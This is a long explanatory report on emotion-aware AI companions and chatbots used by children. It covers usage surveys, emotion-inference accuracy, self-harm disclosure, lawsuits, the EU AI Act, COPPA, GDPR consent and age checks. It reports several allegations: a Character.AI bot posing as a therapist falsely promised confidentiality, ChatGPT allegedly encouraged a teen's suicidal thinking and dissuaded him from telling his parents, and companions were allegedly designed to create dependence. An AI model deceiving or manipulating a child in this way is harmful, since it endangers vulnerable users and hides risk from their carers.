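# Emotion-aware AI companions for children: support, manipulation, and privacy when self-harm risk is detected

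## What emotion-aware companions are and how children use them

An emotion-aware AI companion is a conversational program that estimates how its user feels and adjusts its answers to fit. "AI companion" is the broader term for any conversational AI system built or used for an ongoing personal relationship, so a general chatbot becomes a companion when someone starts telling it about their day. Children use these systems too ("child" here means anyone under 18, "teen" anyone from 13 to 17), and some of them write about loneliness, hurting themselves or wanting to die. Companies, parents, regulators and courts disagree about what should happen when they do.

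### The products

Companion apps sell a relationship with an artificial character. Replika gives each user a single artificial friend, while Character.AI offers a large cast of invented characters, many written by other users. According to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026), people talk with these characters for weeks or months, and Character.AI stores every exchange on its servers. For its 2025 survey *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs*, Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that reviews technology for families, defined companions in terms teens would recognise, roughly as "digital friends or characters you can text or talk with whenever you want."

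Companies built general chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude to answer questions and do tasks, rather than to be companions. A child may first open one for homework and later start confiding in it, without any change to the product. Because the child can type a maths problem and an account of a falling-out with a friend into the same text box, this emotional use is hard for parents to notice and for laws to define.

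Talking toys are plush animals or small robots that use a microphone, a speaker and a language model to hold conversations. The companies Curio and Miko have sold them. The children who use these toys are often too young to type or read a privacy notice. A parent usually sets up the toy through an app. The toy also picks up other speech in the room, so it can record people who never chose to talk to it.

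### One exchange, from message to memory

Suppose a 13-year-old girl comes home and types that nobody sat with her at lunch again and that she is done. The app sends her message to the company's servers. Software there adds text that she does not see: instructions that set the companion's manner, the recent conversation, and perhaps notes from earlier ones. The combined text goes into a large language model, a program that generates text using patterns learned from vast amounts of writing.

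Emotion inference means estimating a person's emotional state from text, voice, face or behaviour. Some products do this with a separate classifier, which returns a label and a score, such as "sadness, 0.8". In others, the model writes a sympathetic reply without recording a feeling, so the estimate shows only in the wording. Both designs produce a guess, because a child who writes "done" could mean done with the school canteen.

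The companion might reply that being left out hurts and ask what happened. Another filter may check the girl's message or the draft reply for signs of danger before she sees a reply. Afterwards, the system may save a short note that she eats lunch alone and is upset about it. A week later, the software adds that note to the model's input, and the companion asks how lunch went. To the girl, this looks like a friend who remembered. The company now also has a written record of a child's distress, which she may not know about.

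### How many children, and for what

Common Sense Media (2026) provides the most detailed recent figures on younger children. Its census of AI use surveyed 1,204 American children aged 9 to 17 in March 2026. Of these, 86% had used AI and 67% had used a chatbot. Among those aged 9 to 12, 58% had used a chatbot. Entertainment and schoolwork are the most common uses. Personal uses are less common but increase with age. The table gives the percentage of AI users in each age group who had ever used AI for each purpose.

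| Purpose | Ages 9–12 | Ages 13–15 | Ages 16–17 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fun or entertainment | 91 | 84 | 91 | 89 |
| Schoolwork or homework | 74 | 91 | 94 | 85 |
| Advice about health or body | 42 | 60 | 75 | 57 |
| Advice about the future or goals | 36 | 54 | 64 | 49 |
| Practising conversations or social skills | 35 | 40 | 50 | 40 |
| Discussing feelings or personal problems | 29 | 39 | 48 | 37 |

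The last row is roughly a third of all American children in this age range, users and non-users together. Most of them discuss their feelings with AI only occasionally. About 13% of AI users do so at least weekly, including 5% who do so daily.

Most children would still talk to a person first about their feelings or personal problems. When asked whom they would choose, 56% said a trusted adult, 32% a friend and 5% a chatbot. Unhappy and lonely children were more likely to choose a chatbot. The share was 16% among those who rated their happiness at 6 or lower out of 10, compared with 2% among those who gave a 9 or 10, and it was 14% among those who often feel lonely. A company that designs for its typical young user will therefore be designing for a child who has somebody else to tell, which is least true of the children most likely to confide in the product.

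Estimates of how many young people use AI for companionship vary considerably, mostly because survey questions differ. The polling company Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital surveyed about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, so many of the respondents are adults. Gault (2026), in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*, reported in November that 33% had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice. Almost 40% of young Brazilians use AI daily, compared with 20% in the United States, Canada and Britain.

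The 2025 Common Sense survey found much higher use, with 72% of American teens having tried an AI companion and 52% using one at least a few times a month, according to the California School Boards Association's *Report explains how and why teens are using AI companions*. But the 72% includes teens who tried a companion only once. The 13% who used one every day are probably a better guide to how many teens have something like a relationship with a companion.

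### What children gain and what worries clinicians

Some of the help children report getting is ordinary. One respondent to the census told Common Sense Media that "we use it for advice on friends or dating or whatever." Children also rehearse hard conversations with AI, which is sensible, and those who find it hard to make friends do this more than others (47%, against 37% of those who have no trouble). A quarter of the children who had discussed their feelings with AI agreed that it sometimes understands them better than most people do. Young Life, a Christian youth organisation, surveyed adolescents and young adults in 11 countries and found that more than a third had an AI companion. Crossmap News' *Global study finds a third of young people have an AI companion* (2026) reported that most of that group found it easier to confide in than some of their friends or relatives.

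Enthusiasm for AI companions varies by country. Gault noted that in the Gallup study, almost half of Austral's users rated their relationship with an AI companion as high quality, but only 12% of Polish users did. In most countries, the most common rating was middling.

In a 2025 health advisory, the American Psychological Association warned that adolescents are less likely than adults to question the accuracy and intent of what a chatbot tells them. Another concern is emotional dependence, in which reliance on a companion displaces other relationships or leaves the child unable to cope without it. Common Sense Media tested several popular companions and found weak age checks, sexual material and dangerous advice, CBS News reported in 2025. The organisation considers AI companionship unsafe for anyone under 18, a position it repeated in *A Comprehensive Report on Teens, Tweens, and AI* (2026).

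Lonely children are over-represented among AI users, but the surveys don't establish why. In the census, 54% of daily AI users felt lonely at least some of the time, compared with 33% of children who used AI less than monthly or never. Gallup found a similar link between loneliness and having an AI friend. Lonely children may turn to chatbots, chatbots may make children lonelier, or something else, such as a move to a new school, may cause both. Neither survey can distinguish between these explanations, as both research teams acknowledged.

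### Distress, self-injury and suicidal thoughts

Clinicians use several terms for what a child might disclose, and a system that confuses these terms will respond badly. Distress is the broadest term and covers any suffering, from a bad week to despair. A distress signal is anything in a conversation that suggests distress, and the girl who ate alone has sent one. Most distress has nothing to do with self-harm and usually calls for attention and a little patience.

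Some children injure themselves on purpose without wanting to die, which clinicians call nonsuicidal self-injury. They often do it to relieve a feeling they cannot otherwise bear. Treating this as a suicide attempt misunderstands the child and may well teach them to hide it. Dismissing it is also a mistake, because young people who injure themselves are more likely than others to attempt suicide later.

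Suicidal thoughts range from a passive wish not to wake up to active thinking about ending one's life. They become a plan when the child has begun to settle details such as when and where. An attempt is something a child does to harm themselves with at least some intention of dying, even if no injury results. Clinicians ask about each of these separately because a child who has passive thoughts and a child who has a plan for tonight need different things from the people around them. Children don't always move through these in order. Most young people who think about suicide never attempt it, and some attempts follow a crisis within hours, with almost no planning.

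"Self-harm risk" is the likelihood that a child will injure themselves, with or without the intent to die. Nobody could judge that likelihood from the word "done" alone, so a school counsellor who heard it would ask another question.

### Two deaths and two lawsuits

Two American families brought these questions to court. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversation with characters on Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued in federal court that October, naming the company, its founders, and Google, which had licensed the company's technology. She alleged in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* that the company had designed its characters to pass for real people, including a therapist and a romantic partner. She also alleged that her son had become dependent on them and that the product lacked reasonable protection for a child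 who spoke of suicide.

Character Technologies expressed sorrow, pointed to safety features it had added, and asked the judge to dismiss the case, arguing that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's output as speech. Google said it had not designed or run the app. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims go forward and declined, at that stage, to treat the output as protected speech. That November Character Technologies closed open-ended chat to users under 18. In January 2026 the parties told the court they had agreed in principle to settle, but they did not publish the terms. No jury weighed the evidence, so the allegations about what caused Sewell's death remain unproven. Other families had brought similar suits by the time the company entered bankruptcy in October 2026 (CBS News, *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*, 2026).

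The other case concerns a general chatbot. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, say he started using ChatGPT for schoolwork. On 26 August 2025 they sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, for wrongful death, product liability and negligence. They allege that ChatGPT's replies encouraged their son's suicidal thinking and gave him information that helped him act on it. According to the encyclopedia entry *Raine v. OpenAI*, they also allege that the replies dissuaded him from telling his parents. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports a further allegation that OpenAI had technology that blocks users who ask for copyrighted material, but chose not to apply it to conversations about self-harm.

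On the day of the filing, OpenAI published a list of safeguards it hoped to improve, including easier access to emergency services. In its formal answer in November 2025, the company denied that ChatGPT had caused the death. It argued that Adam had suicidal thoughts before he used the product, that he had broken terms of use that require anyone under 18 to have a parent's permission, and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. That last point does not fully contradict the parents' account, because a chatbot can repeatedly show a helpline and still continue the conversation that prompted it.

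*Raine* is still pending, and no reported ruling yet settles whether OpenAI is liable for Adam's death. In January 2026 a San Francisco judge ordered it to proceed together with similar claims. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) put the total at 13 cases. By July there were about two dozen, and plaintiffs' lawyers expected 50 or more, in litigation that could last for years, according to Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026). In August Judge Ethan Schulman approved the plaintiffs' lead lawyers, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

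Megan Garcia and Matthew Raine testified before a US Senate subcommittee in September 2025, and California enacted a law on companion chatbots the following month. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states followed on 14 October. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) point out in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the states cite the imitation of human emotion as evidence that the company set out to manipulate users and make them dependent.

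### A confidence that may call for an adult

A companion can seem more private than most people in a child's life because it has no connection to the school and doesn't look upset when the child says something alarming. Some products have explicitly promised secrecy. When consumer groups tested a Character.AI chatbot that posed as a therapist, it told them that "anything you share here stays just between you and me," a line that state attorneys general later presented to the bankruptcy court, as Jones (2026) recounts in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*. The company was in fact storing the conversations. In the census, 71% of children thought that a chatbot might use what they tell it for training, though only 24% were sure.

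Children often don't tell adults about troubling exchanges with chatbots. Of those who had seen a chatbot produce something they felt was wrong for their age, only a third told a trusted adult about the latest occasion. A child who would not mention that is unlikely to volunteer a suicidal thought, and may type it to a companion because no parent seems to be listening. But a child with a suicide plan needs someone who can be there in person. If the system keeps the disclosure private, the only warning may remain on a company's server. Alerting someone may protect that child, but it may also discourage other children from confiding in the companion.

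## Reading a child's feelings: what the system can and may infer

Anything a companion does for an unhappy child starts with a guess about how the child feels. The software may base that guess on words, voice, face or habits of use, but the process is similar for each. The American privacy group EPIC explained in its *Comments to Dutch DPA re Emotion Recognition* (2024) that a system takes in the source, extracts its key components and derives an emotion from them. To derive the emotion, a classifier compares these components, which engineers call features, with patterns it has learned from labelled examples and scores every emotion on a fixed list.

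A score of 0.8 for sadness means only that the input resembles the sad examples far more than the others. Although the scores usually add up to 1, as probabilities do, 0.8 doesn't mean an 80% chance that the child is sad unless someone has checked the scores against similar children. A feeling missing from the list, such as homesickness, can't get a score.

### Text

The program splits a message into words and word fragments and turns each into a list of numbers. A language model then combines these lists, so that "done" gets different numbers after "my homework is" than after "nobody sat with me". Some products use a separate classifier to score emotions from these numbers.

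A short line of text reveals less about the speaker's emotion than one might expect. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?*, gave six models transcripts of emotional speech in which words and tone agreed. From the words alone, the models identified the right emotion 31% to 39% of the time, compared with 26.5% for always guessing the most common emotion. The test used isolated lines from existing speech collections, and newer models have since replaced the ones tested. A companion with access to the whole conversation and months of earlier ones probably does better.

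### Voice

To infer emotion from a voice, software measures pitch, loudness, pace and pauses, or a neural network learns its own features from the recording. *VocalAffectBench* (Debaupte, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) tested six systems on 280 clips. Speakers performed the same short script in three different emotions, so the words could not reveal the emotion. The best system, Gemini 3.5 Flash, chose the correct label out of seven 44.3% of the time. The average was 35.1%, and random guessing would score 14.3%.

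The systems answered "neutral" 45% of the time. They recognised only 15% of the fearful clips and 38% of the sad ones, and they labelled nearly half of the sad clips neutral. When the researchers asked only whether a voice was positive, negative or neutral, the best system reached 66%.

Results on children's voices can look much better. *ChildVox* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used recordings of 70 children aged 6 to 12 who spoke in English and Telugu, with a set number of utterances for each emotion. The best model scored 0.89 at separating anger, happiness, sadness and neutral speech, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed cases and false positives. That model had been trained on recordings of other children from the same collection, and another large speech model trained on the same data scored only 0.53.

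### Face

A facial emotion recognition system finds the face, crops the image and converts the pixels into features. Its final layer, called the head, turns these features into a label. *Whose Face Is It Anyway?* (Hallmen, Kampa and André, 2026) tested five widely used models, all trained on mostly adult faces, using several collections of children's images and video.

| Children's material | Accuracy across the five models | Comparison |
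|---|---|---|
| Posed studio portraits | 66–96% | |
| Portraits with open and closed mouths, ages 2–8 | 49–64% | Untrained adults: 66% |
| Spontaneous video clips | 30–42% | Always answering "happy": 34% |

The conditions in the last row are the closest to those of a child using a tablet, and there the models barely do better than always giving the same answer. In a second set of spontaneous clips, happiness was the only state they detected appreciably better than chance, which makes them poorly suited to a product whose makers promise it will notice when a child is feeling down.

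A little retraining can fix some of this. When Hallmen and colleagues kept the features and retrained only the head on some children's portraits, one model's accuracy on other children in that collection rose from 61% to 87%. Most of the gain came from the first 10 to 25 children. But a head trained on three collections barely improved accuracy on children in a fourth, and two of the five models got worse. A toy maker would therefore need labelled faces of the children who will use the toy, in rooms like theirs, and collecting those is itself intrusive.

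Other systems rate a face on a scale from unpleasant to pleasant instead of choosing a label. One model's agreement with human ratings, where 1 is perfect, fell from 0.68 on familiar images of adults to 0.22 on video of children. It fell just as far on unfamiliar video of adults, so the children's age alone doesn't explain the drop.

### Hour, length and frequency of use

Without a camera or microphone, a company can log that a child opened the app at 1:40 a.m. and stayed for two hours. Software can use such logs to calculate how late the child starts, how long sessions last and how much one night differs from the child's usual pattern, and then attach a label such as "lonely" or "not sleeping".

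Daily use is a weak sign of loneliness. In the Common Sense Media census, 54% of daily users felt lonely at least some of the time, so a rule that labelled every daily user lonely would be wrong about 46% of them. A change in one child's habits is probably more informative than a comparison with other children, though a child may be up late because of exams, a holiday or a new time zone.

### Why an expression is not a feeling

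All of these accuracy figures measure agreement with a label that someone chose, rather than what the person felt. In *VocalAffectBench*, the label is the emotion the speaker agreed to perform. For a portrait, it may be the expression a child was trying to make or the one adult raters saw in the picture. A model that labels portraits more accurately than untrained adults may still be wrong about whether the child in the picture was happy.

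The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and four colleagues made this objection in a 2019 review of research on facial expressions. They asked whether people who feel an emotion reliably make the expected face, whether only that emotion produces it, and whether the link holds across cultures and situations. They found that the links exist but are too loose to support a judgement about one person. For example, angry people scowl only around 30% of the time, and people also scowl when they are concentrating. *Emotion-Detection Applications Built on Outdated Science, Report Warns* (Association for Psychological Science, 2019) reports the reviewers' view that software may detect the movement of a face without detecting its psychological meaning.

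Barrett's team then studied photographs of famous professional actors. The actors used varied faces for the same emotion and similar faces for different ones, as Northeastern Global News reported in *You can’t determine emotion from someone’s facial movements–and neither can AI*. If a scowl had evolved to communicate anger, they would be expected to scowl when portraying anger and at no other time.

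Alan Cowen, Dacher Keltner and colleagues published the most ambitious reply in *Nature* in 2021. They ran a neural network over 6 million videos from 144 countries and found that 16 facial expressions tended to occur in similar situations around the world. This is good evidence that facial expressions aren't arbitrary. However, the network learned its labels from human raters, so it measured what observers see in a face. A real tendency across millions of videos can also be very weak evidence of what one boy feels on a particular evening. Cowen also founded Hume AI, whose speech product identified 38% of the clips in the test by Debaupte and colleagues.

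Unlike facial expressions or tone of voice, text lets a child state a feeling directly, as in "I'm sad". That isn't proof either, because children joke, exaggerate and hide things, but it is the child's own account. When a companion is unsure how a child feels, asking is often the best response.

### Where the errors concentrate

Young children often have their mouths open, and face models are less accurate when they do. Across the five models, accuracy was 46% on open-mouthed portraits and 69% on closed-mouthed ones. In two-thirds of the open-mouth errors, the models chose "surprise". They labelled frightened faces as surprised more often than as frightened (56% against 38%), so a toy that relied on them might respond to a scared four-year-old with delight. Age made little difference within that collection. Accuracy was also lower for South Asian children, at 53% compared with about 60%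 for Black and white children, but there were only ten South Asian children and Hallmen and colleagues treat the result as exploratory.

Scores are much lower for children with developmental conditions. Feng and colleagues tested models on sounds made at home by eight minimally speaking people aged 6 to 23, with labels such as "delighted", "frustrated" and "dysregulated". The best model scored about 0.45 on the full collection, even though it had trained on other sounds from the same people. Gemini 3.5 Flash, which had no such training, scored 0.22 on a balanced sample, where random guessing would score about 0.17.

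For autistic children who speak fluently, errors may begin before the system tries to infer feelings, when software turns their speech into text. The same team tested speech recognisers on interviews in which 180 children, about half of them autistic, talked about emotions and social difficulties. The best recogniser made 40 errors per 100 words, compared with 15 when schoolchildren talked to a virtual science tutor. Recording conditions may explain part of the gap, but a companion that works from the transcript would still be inferring feelings from badly garbled text.

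Much less is known about how dialect affects accuracy. Every clip in *VocalAffectBench* has a General American accent and no background noise, and the children's speech in *ChildVox* is mostly English with few dialects, so neither can provide an error rate for children from Glasgow or Lagos.

Current methods handle sarcasm poorly, so they could misread a 15-year-old who says "great, love my life" sarcastically. When words and tone conflicted, the models that Chen and colleagues tested identified the emotion correctly from audio only 36% to 38.5% of the time, slightly less than the 39% they would have scored by always guessing the most common emotion. Adding a transcript raised the best model's score to only 43%.

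Acted speech hides many of these problems because a performer is trying to be understood. Spontaneous speech is a fairer test, but even then researchers tend to remove the hard cases. *Developing a High-performance Framework for Speech Emotion Recognition in Naturalistic Conditions Challenge* (2025) describes a large podcast collection in which at least five people labelled each clip. The test set leaves out the clips on which they could not agree, but a companion in a child's bedroom would also hear speech that is hard to label.

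### Four permissions and a sad voice at bedtime

An uncertain guess about a child's feelings can still be useful, depending on how it is used. Designers tend to grant a system four permissions together: to infer a feeling, adapt its reply to it, remember it, and use it for another purpose. This is mostly because of how software is built. Once a feeling has been labeled, the label ends up in the model's instructions, the conversation log and the company's analytics unless somebody prevents it.

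A nine-year-old boy says goodnight to a talking toy in a flat voice. If he really sounds sad on 10 nights out of 100, and the toy performs like the average system in *VocalAffectBench*, it would label about 14 of the 100 nights "sad", be right on 4 of them, and miss the other 6 sad nights. The toy would probably do worse in practice, since the benchmark used clear performances without background noise. It can fairly infer at most that he sounds subdued, and a designer could reasonably decide to have it respond only to his words.

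Letting the toy adapt its reply to a boy's apparent sadness is the easiest permission to defend, provided the reply would also suit him if he were just tired. The toy can speak more softly and ask whether he had a long day. If the guess was wrong, he can say no and go to sleep. Telling him he is sad would be worse, because a nine-year-old may believe it. It would also be worse to use his mood to keep him talking past bedtime.

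When the toy saves a guess about the boy's mood, such as "sad at bedtime, Tuesday", it probably loses the score that showed how uncertain the guess was. After those 100 nights, the record holds about 14 such notes, ten of them false, and they look like a pattern of low mood. If the toy needs a memory to be good company, it would do better to keep what the boy told it, for instance that he misses his old dog, than the emotion a classifier inferred from his voice. How long a company may keep either is a separate question.

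Other purposes include choosing which story pack to advertise to his parents, training the next model and filling in a well-meant weekly mood report. That report presents the guess to his mother as a finding about her son, although it was made to soften one sentence. Safety is the most tempting new purpose, but Debaupte and colleagues warn developers not to claim that they can determine a person's inner state or level of risk from voice alone. A sad voice therefore shouldn't set off an alarm by itself, regardless of how a dedicated self-harm classifier rates his words.

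Sensible defaults for this toy would let it infer a child's feelings during the exchange and adapt its tone, but memory of inferred moods would be off and other uses would be ruled out. A parent who agrees to a microphone has not obviously agreed to the toy inferring moods, adapting to them, remembering them, and using them for other purposes.

### What the EU AI Act covers

The European Union's AI Act regulates the first permission more directly than the others. It defines an emotion recognition system as an AI system for identifying or inferring people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data. The Future of Privacy Forum notes in *Red Lines under EU AI Act* that a system must meet every part of this definition to qualify.

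Biometric data come from a person's body or behaviour. Faces, voices, posture and keystrokes all qualify, according to *EU AI Act spotlight on emotional recognition systems in the workplace* (2025) on the law blog Technology's Legal Edge. Draft guidelines class smartwatches that infer feelings from heart rate as high-risk, heise online reported in *Brussels Orders Algorithms*. Time of day and session length are probably not biometric data when a company uses them alone.

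The Act's *Recital 18* excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue from the definition of emotion recognition, along with the mere detection of an obvious expression. The definition therefore covers software that infers a child is happy, but not software that only detects a smile. The toy at bedtime would fall outside it by labelling a child "tired" rather than "sad", which gives its maker a reason to prefer "tired". According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, the draft guidelines don't let a company avoid the rules by calling an angry emotion an "angry attitude". The Commission should adopt the final version by the end of 2026, according to the European Partnership for Democracy's *Intentionality Unlocked*.

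Written text falls outside the definition because it is not biometric data, however much emotion it contains. *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices part II*, by the law firm CMS, lists inference from written text among the Commission's examples of what the ban in schools and workplaces doesn't cover. A system that infers a girl's distress from the rhythm of her typing meets the definition, but one that infers it from what she typed does not.

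The EU AI Act bans emotion recognition in schools and workplaces except for medical or safety reasons. The German regulator Bundesnetzagentur notes in *Prohibited practices* that the ban has applied since 2 February 2025. One of the Commission's examples of a banned use is a system that reads applicants' emotions during an admission test. Lawmakers were concerned about the technology itself as well as privacy. The Act refers to "serious concerns about the scientific basis" of such systems because expression varies so much between cultures and even within one person, as Biometric Update reports in *Is the EU AI Act leaving a backdoor for emotion recognition*.

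| | Voice or face | Written text |
|---|---|---|
| At school | Banned, except for medical or safety reasons | Outside this ban |
| At home | Allowed if otherwise lawful; the child must get a notice | No notice about emotion inference |

Outside schools and workplaces, the Act classes every emotion recognition system as high-risk, which brings heavier duties. According to *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus*, by the law firm Paul, Weiss, those duties start on 2 December 2027, or on 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as toys that fall under EU product safety law. The duty to disclose was not postponed with them, and the National Law Review reports that it has applied since 2 August 2026.

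In guidelines published in July, the European Commission (2026) said that deployers, the organisations that put the system to use, must inform everyone exposed to it, "including children", by the time the exposure begins. That would cover a friend who sleeps over and talks near the toy. The notice may be written, spoken or an icon. For a video game that captures players' emotions from their faces, the Commission suggests a pop-up before the game starts. The Slovenian regulator AKOS, in *AI systems for biometric categorisation and emotion recognition*, adds that the notice must suit its audience. For a five-year-old, that presumably means a spoken notice.

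The AI Act's notice requirement does not oblige a deployer to explain why it infers emotions or what else it does with the data, although data protection law may require both. The Commission stresses that giving the notice does not make the system lawful.

### Does the text exception suit companions?

The general definition leaves out text for good reasons. Any program that answers people in ordinary language has to respond to tone, so a rule that covered text would also apply to customer-service bots and tools that sort product reviews, and children would soon click past the notices. People also choose their words, but they can't always keep their voices from shaking. Unlike a text box, a microphone also picks up bystanders.

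These reasons are weaker for a companion. A girl who types to one every night chooses her words for something that feels like a friend, and she may not know that software is turning them into a record of her moods. The text is also at least as revealing as the voice. In tests by Chen and colleagues, adding the sound to the transcript improved accuracy by only one to five percentage points when words and tone agreed. A talking toy could transcribe a child's speech, discard the recording and infer sadness from the transcript. It might well then fall outside the definition, even though it would give the child's mood much the same label.

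The AI Act requires text companions to disclose that they are AI systems and prohibits certain manipulative and exploitative practices, and data protection law applies to whatever they store. But there is no duty to tell a child that the system infers her feelings from what she writes. For companions, that duty would make more sense if it depended on what the company does with the inference rather than on where it came from. A company that saves an inferred mood, or uses it for anything beyond the next reply, could be required to give the child a notice, whether it inferred the mood from her voice or her typing. It would not need to give notice for an ordinary sympathetic reply.

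## Telling the child what is read and who may be told, and getting consent

Telling a child that software infers her mood does little good unless someone can then agree or refuse. For younger children, the law usually gives that decision to a parent. But it is the child who confides in the software, so the company has to deal with both parent and child, who may want different things.

### The parent's permission

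In the United States, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) applies to companies that run online services directed to children under 13, or that know their services collect personal information from them. The Federal Trade Commission's *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2025) requires these companies to notify a parent and get "verifiable parental consent" before they collect, use or disclose a child's information. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the act, amended the rule in 2025 and gave companies until 22 April 2026 to comply with most of the changes.

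The amended rule requires a parent's separate consent before a company discloses the information to others, unless the product can't work without the disclosure. Disclosure for training AI never counts as necessary. A toy maker could probably send a girl's words to another company's language model to get a reply without this separate consent, but would need it before that company trained a model on them.

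Companies can verify a parent by comparing a photo ID with a live picture of the parent's face, or by asking questions that a 12-year-old in the household couldn't answer. The 2025 amendments also allow consent by text message, followed by a second text, a letter or a phone call. The FTC limits this method to companies that don't disclose children's information, because a child can impersonate a parent more easily by text. For example, a child who has borrowed a parent's phone could approve both texts.

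A company also doesn't need parental consent to record a child's voice if it collects no other personal information, uses the recording only to answer the child's request, and deletes it immediately afterwards. A toy that answers a question about dinosaurs may qualify for this exception. If the toy also saves a note that the child sounded sad, it probably doesn't qualify, because it has used the recording for something else.

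COPPA doesn't require the child's agreement. It also gives parents the right to review what a service has collected from their child, so no company can honestly promise a nine-year-old that her parents will never see her chats.

Under Article 8 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a child can consent to an online service's use of their data from the age of 16, but each country may lower the limit, down to 13. Germany and Ireland kept 16, France chose 15, Austria 14 and Sweden 13. The United Kingdom kept its limit of 13 after leaving the EU. Below the national limit, a parent must give or authorise the consent.

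Article 8 of the GDPR applies only when a company relies on consent as its legal ground for using the data. Companies can sometimes rely on another ground, such as needing the data to fulfil a contract. This is harder for a companion app, because a message about suicidal thoughts is health data, and the GDPR requires a further justification for using it. For a commercial app, that justification is most likely to be explicit consent.

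According to the GDPR's preamble, preventive or counselling services offered directly to a child should not need a parent's consent. A children's helpline fits that description, but a companion company would struggle to claim the exemption while its terms describe the product as no substitute for professional help.

Parental consent works best when the parent is attentive and the child has nothing to fear at home. A boy who is afraid of his father, for example, is unlikely to ask him to approve an app for discussing that fear. Some critics also object to lawmakers deciding how parents should supervise, as the digital rights group EFF does in arguing against a federal proposal in Mullin (2026), *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family*.

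### When a child can decide without a parent

Medicine has dealt with this problem for decades. Victoria Gillick, a mother, challenged official guidance that doctors could give contraceptive advice to girls under 16 without telling their parents. In 1985 Britain's highest court ruled against her by three votes to two. In England and Wales, a child under 16 can now consent to treatment if they have enough understanding and intelligence to grasp fully what it involves, a standard known as Gillick competence. A clinician judges this for each child and each decision, so the same 14-year-old might be competent to agree to counselling but not to a risky operation.

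Many American states let minors consent to some mental health care. California allows this from age 12 for outpatient counselling, if the professional treating the child considers them mature enough. The professional must involve a parent unless, after talking with the child, they think it would be inappropriate. Washington State sets the age at 13.

A 14-year-old who can see a counsellor alone can't necessarily agree alone to an AI companion that listens to the same problems. In the clinic, a trained person has met the child, judged what they understand, and taken on legal duties to act in their interests and keep their confidences. A companion company has usually done none of this, and it may earn more the longer the child keeps talking. Consent to counselling also doesn't include permission for a company to store the conversation, analyse it or train a model on it.

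Still, the reason behind these laws also applies to companions. Some children will avoid help if a parent has to approve it first. A company can take this into account without claiming its users are Gillick competent. For example, it can show a crisis line to any child who needs one, even if a parent hasn't finished setting up the account.

Even when a parent's consent is legally sufficient, the company can also ask for the child's own agreement, called assent. Under American rules on medical research, assent must be affirmative, and a failure to object doesn't count. By that standard, a child hasn't assented to a toy's microphone just because he keeps playing with the toy.

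Assent also requires that saying no has some effect. The American Academy of Pediatrics advised doctors in 1995 not to ask for a child's views unless they intend to take them seriously, and to tell the child when treatment will go ahead regardless. A companion could follow the same rule by asking whether the child wants it to remember things between chats, and turning memory off if the answer is no. If the company will alert a parent to a suicide plan whatever the child wants, it should tell the child so and not present the alert as a choice.

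### How a company learns that a user is a child

All these rules depend on the company knowing the user's age. The cheapest way to find out is to ask, but many children lie. The British regulator Ofcom found in 2022 that about a third of children aged 8 to 17 with a social media profile had one that gave their age as 18 or over.

False ages affect the records as well as the conversation. Attorneys general from 39 states and the District of Columbia told the bankruptcy court that Character.AI had 2.1 million US accounts whose owners said they were under 18, and that it may have recorded other children's data as adults'. They want any buyer to use effective age checks, according to Rijo (2026) in *Character.ai faces 40 attorneys general over who can buy its users' chats*. Kentucky sued the company in January, alleging that it had no meaningful age verification, failed to get parental consent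 for children under 13, and used what minors confided to improve its model, according to Jones in the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz's *Kentucky Attorney General Files Lawsuit Against Character AI*.

Checking an identity document is more accurate, but many children don't have one, and some will borrow an older sibling's. It also creates a collection of documents worth stealing. In October 2025 the chat platform Discord said a breach at an outside contractor may have exposed ID photos of about 70,000 users, many of whom had submitted them to prove their age.

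Software can instead estimate age from a photo of a face, without learning the person's name. When the American standards institute NIST tested six such systems in 2024, the best was wrong by about three years on average. That is accurate enough to tell a nine-year-old from a 30-year-old, but not a 12-year-old from a 13-year-old, which is the distinction COPPA depends on.

The newest method, age prediction, estimates age from how someone uses an account. OpenAI has said its system considers signals such as how long the account has existed and when its owner is usually active. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), the company automatically moves users into a teen version if the system estimates they are under 18 or if they give an age between 13 and 17. Age prediction can identify children who lied about their birthday without requiring most users to show a document.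 The announcement gives no error rate.

Even a fairly accurate system would make many mistakes. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 users are children and that the system classifies 90% of children and 90% of adults correctly. It would miss 10 children and treat 90 adults as children, so half of the 180 people in the teen version would be adults. OpenAI lets adults correct the mistake by verifying their age, for instance with a selfie, so some people still have to give up some privacy. An estimate of "under 18" also doesn't distinguish a 17-year-old from a nine-year-old who needs a parent's consent.

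Age prediction reduces adults' privacy too, because the company has to analyse their behaviour to find the children. If the system also uses what people write, their age is one more thing it infers from what they confide.

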